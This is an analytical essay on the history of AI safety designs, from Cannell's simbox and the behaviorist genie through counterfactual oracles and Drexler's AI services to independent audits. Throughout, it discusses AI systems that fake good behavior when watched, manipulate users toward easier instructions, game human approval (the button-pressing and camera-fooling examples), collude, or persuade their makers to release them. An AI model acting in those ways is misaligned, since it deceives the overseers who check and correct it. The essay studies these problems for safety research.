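Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain on the forum LessWrong, took Chalmers's idea of a simulated world in a different direction. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), he proposed raising a community of human-like AIs that would believe they were human and that their virtual world was real. He revived the plan in 2022, in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, to train and test much more capable systems. A simbox is a sealed simulation whose inhabitants learn only what their world contains. If that world has no computers, they lack the concepts needed to suspect that they live in a simulation. Developers would watch how the AIs treated one another, keep the designs that produced unselfish behaviour, and try again with improved versions.

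Chalmers's main reason for keeping an AI ignorant of its makers was that it might otherwise persuade them to release it. Cannell's plan relies more on another benefit, which is that tests of the AI are more trustworthy. An AI that has never heard of its examiners has no reason to fake good behavior, as it could if it knew about them and thought they were watching.

But the plan withholds much less about people than Chalmers advised. Cannell's agents live among minds modelled on human ones. They would learn how to comfort those minds and bargain with them, and presumably how to deceive them. They would not know that anyone exists outside the simulation. If one of them found out, most of what it understood about its neighbours would probably apply to its makers too. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, such an agent could have a very detailed human model, learned from simulated people.

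This exchange may be sensible if the aim is an AI that cares about others, since it is hard to care about people without some understanding of them. But the plan's safety then depends on keeping one fact secret, and on the agent's unselfishness towards its neighbours extending to strangers who have deceived it all its life. Developers also could not train the AI on ordinary human writing, because so much of it mentions computers, simulations and the testing of AI.

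## Task-directed AI and a design that does not model minds, 2014 to 2017

Cannell's simulated agents would have understood people well without knowing that real people existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on the Arbital wiki considered nearly the opposite design, an AI that takes orders from people but understands very little about how they think. This design only makes sense for an AI with limited tasks, so it depended on an earlier shift toward building AIs of that kind.

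### From all human values to one job

Yudkowsky had thought a lot about Sovereigns, AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own. In his main example, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and act on it. He came to suspect that this might be impossibly hard in practice. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), he reported that MIRI and related organisations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task-directed AI.

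Limiting an AI to one job at a time gives its makers less to describe and removes several parts of the alignment problem. The users decide whether the job is good for the world in the long run, so nobody has to teach the AI to judge that. The AI can also ask them questions before it starts and while it works. Because the job ends, the AI needs only limited abilities and resources, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Arbital suggests that these differences may reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". They also create a new danger, because whoever gives the orders will be continually tempted to misuse that power.

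Yudkowsky illustrates the remaining problems with an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI has to work out that it should change the cars and not the pixels coming from its webcam. It must not paint everything pink to be sure of catching every car, run over people in its way, or save money with poisonous paint. If somebody presses an abort button, the AI and any machines it has built should stop safely. Yudkowsky hoped that a rule against large side effects would cover much of this, because a big effect should be easier to define than a bad one. But an AI might satisfy a careless version of that rule by altering people's brains so that nobody noticed the pink cars.

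Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, doubted that an AI could carry out instructions well if it could not predict its users. He saw little hope of defining "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call harmful. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might safely make a burrito and report any large effects it expected, even if it could not predict what people would think of the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society.

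Christiano also argued that once an AI worked safely with human instructions, its makers could have it predict most of those instructions and consult a person only occasionally, since people can't take part in every decision. Yudkowsky was worried about the rare case that differs from all the others. In his example, a person can see into ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" about the tenth, which contains white ones. The guess is sensible, but it is wrong in the one case where the AI needed the person. Christiano thought such mistakes would mostly be harmless, because even a weak model of people predicts that they won't order their own deaths.

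If Christiano was right that an AI needs to predict the user well to follow instructions, an AI without a human model would be unreliable even at small tasks.

### Pivotal acts

An AI can be safe without reducing the danger from other people's AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives the examples of Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. It defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, which in practice means one that ends, or at least greatly reduces, the danger from unsafe AI projects. The definition is strict so that researchers can't count a project as pivotal just because it might help a little. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, do not qualify.

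This is a hard standard for an AI that doesn't understand minds, but Arbital has an example that is supposed to meet it. The AI uses molecular nanotechnology to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as computer programs. Its users then copy fifty researchers into the device and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each day outside the device would give the researchers more than 27 years to work on AI alignment. They might still fail, but they would no longer have to rush to finish before somebody else built a dangerous AI.

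Most of the work in this example is physics, chemistry and engineering, so skill in handling matter looked sufficient. But the example is awkward because the device exists to run human minds, and the AI would have to get it right without simulating whole brains as a test. Arbital lists a separate open problem of how to ask for a simulation accurate enough that the copied person isn't psychotic. An AI that can't model minds would have difficulty noticing if the person were. Rohin Shah later had doubts about pivotal acts in general.

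### The behaviorist genie

Arbital defines a behaviorist genie as an AI whose makers have prevented it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied people's behavior without discussing their mental states. An earlier name was "Butlerian genie", from a commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against machines that resemble the human mind.

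An approved model might represent a user as a source of typed orders, a few of which contain mistakes, but not as someone who gets tired, trusts confident experts and wants to go home. The restriction covers artificial minds as well as human ones, and possibly the AI's own mind. Arbital lists four difficulties that the restriction might ease: mind crime, deception and manipulation of the programmers, recursive self-improvement, and the modelling of distant superintelligences.

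### Mind crime

Bostrom used the term "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* for moral harm that happens inside an AI's own computations. *Superintelligence 12*, from the online reading group on the book, summarises his example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI might also simulate beings for blackmail, or to make someone outside unsure whether they are in a simulation.

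An AI could create a person without intending to. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* had explained the problem in 2008 with an analogy from astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with cycles that did not much resemble the real solar system. Later astronomers simulated simplified planets from moment to moment, accurately enough to infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. An AI looking for the most accurate predictions of a person might similarly end up simulating the person's thoughts from moment to moment. If asked whether it was conscious, the AI's model of the person would answer yes, for much the same reasons as the person.

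Such a model might itself be a person, distinct from the one it represents. An AI may test a great many hypotheses about somebody and delete the ones that turn out to be wrong, so the number of victims could be enormous (Yudkowsky wrote of trillions).

The weakest part of the argument is the step from accurate prediction to detailed simulation. Engineers can predict how quickly a crowd will leave a stadium without simulating anyone's thoughts, and perhaps an AI could predict conversations with similar shortcuts. Yudkowsky thought conscious models were likely but not certain. Some people expected a model full of abstractions to be unconscious, and he replied that they had no way to know this. One member of the reading group doubted whether mind crime belongs among the failures that Bostrom called malignant, since it leaves actual humans free to carry on with their lives.

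A behaviorist genie would avoid this harm if every model it was allowed to use was too simple to be sentient. One way to check is with a nonperson predicate, Yudkowsky's term for a test that returns 1 for every program that is a person and either 0 or 1 for everything else. A result of 0 means the program is definitely not a person. A test that always returned 1 would meet this definition but would stop the AI from running any program, so a useful test must also return 0 for enough programs for the AI to do its job. Yudkowsky admitted that he had only trivial tests of this kind. He did not want an AI to search for a useful one, because it might create people while learning what consciousness is.

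### Manipulation, self-improvement and distant minds

Manipulation can also arise without ill will. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky observed that an AI built to follow instructions will, by default, predict more success if its instructions are easier. Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, restated this as a warning about formulas. Suppose an AI chooses the policy that maximises X, the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If the instructions are a constant, the AI can raise X only by doing the work well, but if they are a variable inside X, it can also do so by getting the user to ask for something easier. A behaviorist genie could still have this incentive, but because it does not model minds, it would have little idea what to say to the user.

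In recursive self-improvement, an AI redesigns itself to be more capable, then uses the added ability to do so again. An AI that understood little about minds, including its own, should find this harder. Arbital says only that this limit would hopefully make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible", which seems about right, because an AI that was very good at manipulating matter could still build itself faster chips.

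The last difficulty could arise if an AI tried to work out what an advanced alien civilisation would do, perhaps to explain why nobody has seen any aliens. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes several ways this could go wrong. The AI might run a hostile superintelligence inside itself, which could then take control. It might give in to a threat that it had only imagined an alien mind making. It might decide that it was probably living in an alien simulation. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains how aliens could encourage that belief by running many copies of similar AIs, so that this one couldn't tell whether it was a copy. An AI built to obey whoever causes the keystrokes it receives might then conclude that it should obey an alien instead of its programmers.

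No known job for a task-directed AI requires thinking about aliens, so forbidding it would barely limit the AI's usefulness. Christiano was not worried about this. He thought it would matter only if AI development on Earth was so slow that speculating about aliens became the best way to build a powerful AI. He also warned that raising such concerns would get safety researchers dismissed as crazy.

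### How the restriction might work

Arbital suggests two broad designs. In one, the AI may be able to modify itself, but it detects when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and switches to an approved model. In the other, the AI does not improve itself, its makers know all its algorithms, and they have shaped it to have little ability to model people.

The self-modifying design needs a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans have partly affected. The restriction must also survive the AI's changes to itself. Arbital calls the general problem epistemic exclusion and illustrates it with an AI that never knows, or wants to know, what is in your basement, whatever else it learns about the world.

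The design with known algorithms starts from limited models, so its makers mainly have to stop new ones from forming elsewhere. Supervisors could approve each new subject before the AI studied it, but if the AI proposed a new way of modelling humans every second, they would have 86,400 proposals to check each day.

In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky described the aim of such limits as "don't run the search", rather than making sure that the search returns a safe answer. He warned that good limits are harder to find than they look, because an AI can often derive a particular ability from more general ones. For example, an AI that can model complicated systems in general might be able to model a person the same way.

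Even a perfect restriction would leave some problems unsolved, including how to make the AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. The specification problem would also remain, and would be harder.

### Insulation for a house

Suppose the users ask a behaviorist genie for a better insulating board for houses. The genie can calculate how fast heat passes through a foam and whether the foam burns without knowing that anybody will live there. It can't learn from physics whether "better" means warmer, thinner or cheaper, but the users can supply target numbers. Cost depends on people, since other buyers affect the price of the raw materials. A list of current prices might be enough for a small order, but if the board would use up half the world's supply of a material, the genie would need to predict the market.

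After that, someone has to install the board. Asbestos insulates well and does not burn, but much of its harm came from workers cutting it and breathing the dust. An AI that considered only the finished wall might choose something similar. To reject it, the AI needs to know about lungs, which the restriction allows, and also that builders saw boards to size and often don't wear masks. A simple rule, such as assuming that someone will cut every board without a mask, would cover this and fit easily into an approved class of models. But the users have to think of that rule, and they will forget other facts of this kind.

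Human feedback is a greater problem. Yudkowsky described someone teaching an AI to recognise strawberries by pressing a button whenever an object is a strawberry. The AI could learn to look for strawberries or for whatever makes this person press the button, and both goals fit the training examples. Similarly, an AI trained on a user's approval of insulation samples could learn to seek approval instead of good insulation. If it also understood the user well, it could plan how to win approval for a bad board, which a behaviorist genie couldn't do in any detail.

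An AI that does not model minds might still arrive at a deceptive result by accident. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list of problems, Christiano described an experiment in which a system positioned a block so that it looked to the cameras as if it was in a slot, when it was far away. The system did not need to understand people to do this. Similarly, an AI that keeps whatever passes inspection may end up with boards that only look good, even if it knows nothing about the inspector.

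### Would anyone accept the handicap?

Christiano objected to the design in a comment on Arbital's behaviorist genie entry. He thought it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, unless one very well-coordinated group had taken over the world or the whole world had become very well coordinated. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He thought that if an AI was safe until it started thinking about people, something must be deeply wrong with it that would probably cause trouble in another way.

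His objection about usefulness is hard for any company with competitors to answer. His other objection seems less decisive, because a precaution can be worth having even against a fault that shouldn't exist. But the precaution might also hide the fault, because if a system can't manipulate anyone, its makers get no warning that it would if it could.

The same worry about usefulness came up in a forum discussion of MIRI's technical agenda. One commenter agreed that an AI should stay safely contained in most cases if its makers kept it as a tool, gave it no sophisticated ability to model people socially and never connected it to the internet. But the commenter did not think this would be very useful, because owners would have immense incentives to give their AIs broader abilities and let them act on their own. In automated trading, for example, programs already made trades within fractions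 of a second, too fast for a person to check them.

### An oracle that gains nothing from manipulation

Stuart Armstrong proposed a different solution, which he called a counterfactual oracle. It put no limit on what the AI could know about people but removed its reason to manipulate them. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst case, in which at least one of the oracle's possible answers would get it released and the oracle could identify which one. An ordinary oracle whose goal was to be released would give that answer.

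The counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. A user asks for some quantity F that people can measure later, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle writes down an answer o.
2. A random event E, called an erasure, happens with a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does anyone read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until the true value of F is known and scores the oracle on its accuracy.

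The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score for reporting the true average of F, for example −(F − o)². An answer that persuades its reader to release the oracle earns nothing, because the reward is always 0 when there is a reader. The oracle can only gain by being accurate when its answer has no effect on anyone, so its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure.

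Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. One of these would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If investors and customers saw one, the profit would be 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast, so a forecast of 6 would produce a profit of 7.8. An ordinary oracle scored on published forecasts would do best by forecasting 10.5, because publishing that forecast would produce a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. For the counterfactual oracle, with an erasure in 1% of cases, forecasting 10.5 has an expected reward of 0.01 × −(6 − 10.5)², or about −0.2, while forecasting 6 has an expected reward of 0, so it forecasts 6.

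During training, the network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because the company forecast to make 6 makes 7.8 once people have read the forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (June 2026) mainly objects to such questions because the answer describes the wrong world whenever the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe. The alternative is to ask for a forecast that will still be right after people read it, but there may be several of those. A bank might survive if the oracle forecasts that it will and fail if the oracle forecasts that it won't, so the choice of forecast would determine which happens.

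An oracle used for warnings should predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted harm. If an oracle says that a dam will fail unless somebody reads the warning, its users can repair the dam.

The design has practical limits too. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer has been erased. After an erasure, users must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, because the oracle gets feedback only on questions whose answers are erased, which might be 1% of them.

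A counterfactual oracle could be useful for economic forecasting, which a behaviorist genie would do badly. The oracle's safety depends on the reward working as intended, which requires an automatic scorer that resists tampering and an oracle whose goal covers only the current question, not anything after it shuts down. If either assumption fails, the oracle may both try to manipulate people and be very good at it, whereas a behaviorist genie with a faulty goal would still be bad at manipulation. The oracle design also does not address mind crime, and may make it more likely, because a more accurate model of the investors increases the oracle's reward.

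## Limiting what a problem solver knows: Drexler's proposals, 2015 to 2019

A behaviorist genie has to stay ignorant of minds while it becomes good at other things, and Arbital only sketched how developers might achieve this. Eric Drexler, who in 1986 had proposed confining AI, worked on the more general problem of limiting what an AI knows. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) described how developers could strip an AI of nearly everything it knows, keep its ability to learn, and then teach it a single subject. Drexler had discussed strategies for managing untrustworthy AI with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. Minsky suggested that he write them up, but Drexler says he procrastinated.

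Drexler assumed a fairly bad situation in which AI systems can write better AI systems, but nobody understands how they work inside or has solved the problem of controlling them. People will use them anyway because they are so valuable. Developers can't delete the dangerous parts of an AI's knowledge because they can't read that knowledge, so Drexler suggested using the AI to build a much smaller one.

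### Measuring knowledge in bits

The proposal relies on the difference between being able to learn something and knowing it. A baby can learn any human language but doesn't know any yet. Some babies grow up to be professors, so a general ability to learn doesn't require starting with a stock of facts.

Drexler used minimum description length (MDL) to separate the two in a machine. A thing's MDL is the number of bits in the shortest statement from which someone could rebuild it exactly. For example, writing out 1,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1 takes 1,000 bits. The instruction "repeat 01 five hundred times" needs 2 bits for the pattern, about 10 for the number and a few for "repeat". If ten of the digits break the pattern, giving the position of each takes about 10 bits, so the description grows by roughly 100 bits and is still much shorter than the full list. Digits from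 coin tosses would almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.

The same measure applies to an AI program, and how much knowledge can be left out depends on how the program is tested. Suppose a program that can learn languages takes 1 million bits, and adding a 50,000-word English dictionary, at 100 bits a word, brings it to 6 million. If the test lets each version study a dictionary before it has to use English, both pass, and a developer who wants the shortest program will choose the one without the built-in dictionary. If the program has to use English straight away, it needs the built-in dictionary.

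Drexler's procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers choose a broad set of learning tasks and prepare lessons for each.
2. They have the existing AI rewrite an AI system, possibly a copy of itself, to be as short as possible while still passing the tasks after the lessons. Drexler wrote this as Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI, where the initial AI is both the author and the thing rewritten.
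3. They give the short program general practice in learning.
4. They make several copies and teach each one a single subject, using material whose contents they control. Drexler called this knowledge metering.
5. They may then shorten each specialist again, so that it keeps only what its subject requires and perhaps loses the ability to learn.
6. They start each new job from the same saved copy, so that the specialist does not build up knowledge from one job to the next.

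Drexler expected the short program to keep something like mathematics, logic and statistics, and to lose whatever depends on history or measurement. It could not rederive such facts without new information. Thinking about grammar would not tell it whether its makers spoke English or Klingon, and chemistry depends on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. The program should also lose any plans for the outside world, since a specific plan must contain a lot of detail about that world.

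Drexler's approach answers *That Alien Message* better than simply withholding data does, because the AI starts out with so little to reason from. But its lessons and jobs would contain clues, and Drexler admitted that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge.

Limiting the number of bits is not much of a safeguard in itself. One million bits can hold 125,000 characters of plain text, or about 20,000 words, enough for a short book on how to persuade people. Pressure to make the program even shorter should remove such material, but this depends on the AI rewriting the program properly. If developers suspected the AI of hiding something, Drexler thought they could start again from an earlier saved version that had not yet become dangerous. He also pointed out that a program can replace a needlessly complicated structure with a simple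 one without understanding what was in it.

Drexler left open how to measure description length in practice. He suggested that a description might refer to ready-made algorithms in a library and count only the reference toward its length. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one item from about a million. If one of those items were a language model trained on human writing, a 20-bit reference could give the short program a detailed model of humans, so developers would have to check the library as carefully as the lessons.

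### The engineering-design system

A narrow specialist can solve only part of most problems. Drexler's examples included theorem provers and designers of hypersonic aircraft, and he proposed joining such specialists together to do larger jobs. He worked out one case in an appendix, a system that designs things for human users. If someone asked it for a better insulating board, the job would go through these parts:

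1. A "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses the board with the user in words and drawings. It knows about the engineering field, the user's language and the user's preference settings.
2. A specification generator turns the result into a formal description that is essentially physical, such as limits on heat flow, weight and thickness.
3. Design generators propose boards, drawing on a catalogue of earlier designs.
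4. Design evaluators score the proposals, with help from programs that simulate heat or fire. A curator adds good new designs to the catalogue.
5. A specification explainer turns physical descriptions back into a form the bot can show the user. It can also report that a requirement is ambiguous, or that no board could meet it.

The parts that invent and test the board don't need to communicate with anyone. They receive numbers and return numbers, and could do so without any information that people exist. The bot has a small model of humans, but the engineering doesn't use it.

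Drexler did not single out knowledge of people as a special danger. He named "language, politics, and geophysics" as knowledge a narrow specialist could do without. Psychology and sociology appear in his report only in a long table of academic disciplines, along with divinity and space sciences. The engineering parts would lack knowledge of people, as they would of earthquakes, because their job does not require it.

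Drexler's rule has a practical advantage over the behaviorist genie because developers would only have to decide what to teach a system, while the genie's makers may need to detect every attempt to model a mind. But the rule gives no protection when a job requires knowledge of people. A system that specializes in advertising, for example, would still learn psychology.

The specification problem also remains. The explainer can point out that two requirements conflict, but it can't detect that the user forgot to mention builders who cut boards without wearing a mask.

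Drexler acknowledged that his techniques could not ensure safety by themselves, since people could combine safe specialist systems into a dangerous one. He also noted that circuit design and strategic planning are both ways of finding means to an end, and that there is no sharp line between them.

### AI services

The 2015 proposal was mostly a solution for developers who already had an AI they couldn't trust. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers need not get into that position. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services. He was responding to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself, learns to do everything and pursues its own goals.

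A service is a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah, in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined it as an AI system that delivers limited results for some task using limited resources and time. Translating a document and designing a spacecraft are both services. Another is developing new services, so together the services could eventually do anything a general agent could, even if no single service could.

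Drexler gave several reasons to expect this arrangement to be safer:

- A service has nothing to gain from long-term schemes. Google's translation program has no goal beyond the sentence in front of it, and this would still be true if it were far more intelligent. Gathering money or avoiding shutdown would only waste its time.
- Training a system hard for one task tends to remove other abilities, as long as the training also penalises the use of computing power. Drexler compared this to a race car, which can't carry a busload of passengers.
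- A system can stop learning once its developers release it, so what they tested is what people use.
- Services can check one another. If several systems propose answers and others look for faults in them, a single critic that refuses to go along can spoil a deception. Drexler thought that collusion would be even less likely if the systems had different knowledge and no memory of earlier rounds.

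Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A race car has no passenger seats because seats are heavy, but a company that uses one AI model for thousands of tasks has no reason to remove an ability just because one task doesn't need it. Shah also doubted that separating learning from use would answer the usual worry. An AI might learn or plan while working, for instance by writing notes to itself in external memory, even though its program never changes.

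In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why a service that only makes plans would be safe. Someone could ask it for a plan to cure cancer, get one that would cause human extinction, and pass it straight to another service that carries out plans. Shah conceded that his first answer was wrong. He still thought it would help to have the dangerous goals in the plan, where people could look for them, rather than hidden inside the AI, but he couldn't say exactly why this would make the problem easier. His point seems right as long as somebody reads the plan, but Dai was imagining a user who had removed that step to save time.

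### Knowing about people and staying on task

In 2019 Drexler still listed knowledge metering and his other controls from 2015 among the options open to developers. But he no longer thought a system had to be ignorant to be safe, and his main example was translation. A good translator has to know about human motives, cultural references and sport, as well as technical subjects. To translate a veiled threat, a translator has to recognise that the speaker means to frighten somebody. Drexler expected strong incentives to give translation systems more of this knowledge. Even so, a translation system takes in one text and puts out another, and he saw no reason why knowing more about people would make it do anything else.

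Drexler departs here from the case against human models. He relied on training to determine what a system does with its knowledge, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant, who published their post about a month later, worried about mistakes in the training or the code. Understanding fear simply makes a translator better if the training works as intended, but it could make the result much worse if the training fails.

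Drexler considered it an open question how wide a range of tasks resembles translation. He thought the same broad understanding could create enormous risks if companies run by AI used it to maximise profit without restriction. He also mentioned XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and keeping conversations going as long as possible. XiaoIce's task is clearly defined, but that task is to hold people's attention.

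Advice is a harder case than translation, because an adviser that knows its client could choose its words to get its way. Drexler's solution was to change what the adviser's training rewards. Suppose an AI can offer its client either of two plans. A dull plan would save $10 million, but the client has only a 50% chance of following it. A flattering plan would save $8 million, and the client has a 90% chance of following it. If developers reward the AI for money actually saved, the flattering plan is worth 0.9 × 8 = $7.2 million on average and the dull one only 0.5 × 10 = $5 million. If they instead reward it for what each plan would save if the client followed it, the dull plan scores higher, at $10 million to $8 million, and the AI has no reason to flatter the client.

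The wording of that rule matters because, if developers averaged the savings of only the clients who followed the advice, the AI could raise its score by discouraging badly run companies from following it. Developers would instead need to estimate what the plan would do for any client who received it, including those who turned it down.

Drexler expected competition to work against this solution. If developers measure success by how many people use their adviser, the advisers that give the most appealing advice will do best, and he thought appealing advice would often be harmful. He compared it to false news stories that attract attention. He therefore expected the main danger to come from people using AI to deceive others for profit and power, rather than from an AI that manipulates its makers because of a bug.

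### Models of human approval

Drexler tolerated human models and also recommended building one, a system that predicts whether people would approve or disapprove of an action or event. He credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that most writing is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. A model of approval could learn from news, novels, advice columns, sitcoms, court records and works of moral philosophy. Developers could also invite the public to invent cases it gets wrong, and train it on those.

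Such a model would help with the specification problem. In the engineering-design system that Drexler described in 2019, it would supply ordinary requirements that users forget to mention, reject designs with side effects that people would hate, and suggest questions to ask before work begins. If the model predicted that people would care a lot about some feature but couldn't predict whether they would like it, the system should ask them.

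In the insulating board example, a model of approval would predict that people object to dust that causes lung disease, and could be used to reject the board on that ground without any instruction from the user. But something else has to predict that sawing the board makes dust and that builders will breathe it. Drexler made clear that predicting what people would think of an event is a separate task from predicting the event. A model of approval therefore works best against harmful steps already in a plan, and may miss consequences that nobody foresaw.

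InstructGPT's reward model, which came three years later, is a narrower version of this idea. It covers only an assistant's answers, while Drexler wanted predictions about anything that might happen in the world. He acknowledged that people disagree about what they approve of. He thought useful standards might be fairly simple for a self-driving car but impossible to work out for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

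Drexler wanted to build almost exactly the predictor that Kumar and Garrabrant gave as their example of a human model, and use it as a safety device. Kumar and Garrabrant thought such a predictor could spoil an independent audit, a human check that the AI has not been fitted to pass. Drexler saw a different danger, that people with bad aims could also use models of approval. For example, someone who wants to sell a harmful product could use one to find out which description of it people will accept.

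Drexler's main protection was to keep the model separate from the systems that act. On its own, the model only answers questions, and developers can test it without worrying that it has a goal that gives it a reason to deceive them. The separation also suggests a compromise that Drexler did not spell out, in which the parts that design the board could work without information about people, while a model of approval checks their finished work.

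The separation would not be perfect, because the designer would learn something about people from each verdict. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry up to 1,000 bits, and a designer that kept adjusting its boards in response would gradually learn what wins approval. Restarting the designer from a saved copy would erase what it had learned, but it would then repeat its mistakes.

### Would anyone build AI this way?

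Drexler thought that Vinge's objection, that competition favours the more dangerous machines, largely doesn't apply to AI services, because companies already develop AI as services. Customers want a car driven or a theorem proved, and a general agent that improves itself would offer them nothing that a large enough set of services couldn't. He also thought that leaders could keep important decisions for themselves without losing much. Intercepting a missile requires speed, but a country has time to choose its nuclear strategy, and an AI that could make an excellent choice could instead suggest several excellent options for leaders to choose from.

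This argument supports dividing up the work, but it does not show that the parts can do their jobs with limited knowledge. Drexler expected competition to reward translation systems with more knowledge of people, which suggests that some parts would work better with it. Leaving out that knowledge would barely affect a part that designs circuits, but it would make one that deals with customers much worse at its job.

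The main published objection is that a single integrated system may work better. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed these ideas with Drexler several times, made this case in *Comments on CAIS* (short for "comprehensive AI services") in January 2019. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

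Ngo gave the example of writing his comments. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and connect it to a wide range of other things he knew. He did not see how separate services could share that work. He also expected many services to need the same basic abilities, and thought it would be more efficient to combine them in one system that could learn new tasks quickly.

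Ngo and Shah pointed to the success of end-to-end training, in which one network learns a whole task, from raw input to final output, without people dividing it into steps. By 2019 this approach had overtaken hand-built combinations of parts in computer vision and language processing. Ngo thought this was because people aren't clever enough to design the best internal structure. Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because they need less computing power, but expected a single agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

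Drexler answered that end-to-end training suits individual tasks, and that broad ability consists of a great many tasks. He thought the best way to achieve it was to combine systems that each do one thing well. In his view, a general agent only seems simpler because its complexity is hidden. But this mostly fails to answer Ngo's point about shared abilities, since hidden complexity adds little work for the developer if training produces it automatically.

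Ngo also doubted that people would stay in control of a system of services. If a chief executive can't improve on the AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep them, and it may end up with one AI system told to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Even if every service were limited, something would have to choose among them and combine them for new jobs. Ngo thought this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow plans for a long time, so it could be dangerous in the way Drexler hoped to avoid.

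AI assistants have since developed more as Ngo and Shah expected. Companies now train one large model on text of every kind and use it for translation, programming and conversation. Drexler still expects specialisation, and in a June 2025 article in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he suggested that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. That may be true of how people use these models, but it would not restore the separation in his engineering-design system, because a network that both talks to the user and designs the board can draw on everything it has learned about the user while it designs.

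## The safety arguments of 2019

Drexler trusted training to keep a system on its task, however much it knew about people. Kumar and Garrabrant set out what could go wrong if the training failed or taught the system the wrong thing. They wrote mostly about two dangers. People may be unable to check the work of an AI that understands them, and a mistake in building such an AI may do more harm than the same mistake in one that doesn't.

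### Independent audits

Suppose a team has built a very capable AI and wants it to design the mass transit system for a new city. The team isn't certain the AI is safe, but is confident enough to try it. It runs the AI in a sandbox on data about an imaginary city, and then on much stranger imaginary cities to test how it handles unfamiliar cases. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. Should the team now give the AI the real city's data and build what it proposes?

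Kumar and Garrabrant thought that how far reviewers can trust a design that looks good depends a lot on whether the AI that produced it models people. If it doesn't, the simplest explanation is that the design is good. An AI that models people could also have produced the design by working out what reviewers like. For example, it might report a transit plan's short average journey time but leave out that hospital cleaners who finish at 3 a.m. would have no way to get home.

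The worry comes from the difference between what people want and what they approve of. The city wants trains that work well for decades, but the reviewers have only a few weeks of reading to base their opinion on. An AI fitted to their approval will also serve what the city wants as long as the two match. When they differ, the audit can't show which one the AI served, because the audit itself consists of people approving or disapproving.

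People also want not to be fooled, so an AI that had fully captured their preferences would not fool them. But Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that the team would then be relying on the AI to have learned those preferences correctly, which is part of what the audit should check. They compared the problem to an exam, where a student's mark reflects what they know if they study the subject, but increasingly reflects skill at passing exams if they study past papers instead.

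"Thoughts on Human Models" described the loss of independence in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If an AI uses a model of human judgement to produce its designs, the designs share more mutual information with the judgement that people use to check them, which makes the check less independent.

OpenAI ran into a mild case of this later that year. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Paid labellers picked the best of four summaries 60,000 times. They preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences.

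The researchers disagreed with their labellers, writing in OpenAI's blog post about the same work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They suspected that the labellers had picked copied text to work quickly, since copying is very easy to check. This did little harm because copied sentences are usually true, and the researchers found 29 of 30 news summaries accurate.

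They discovered the problem by reading the summaries themselves, and nobody had trained the model on their opinions. A human auditor can therefore be fairly independent if they don't share the habits the system has learned. Human audits help less with mistakes that most people make. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincing answer that tells users what they want to hear over a correct one.

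### What an audit is worth

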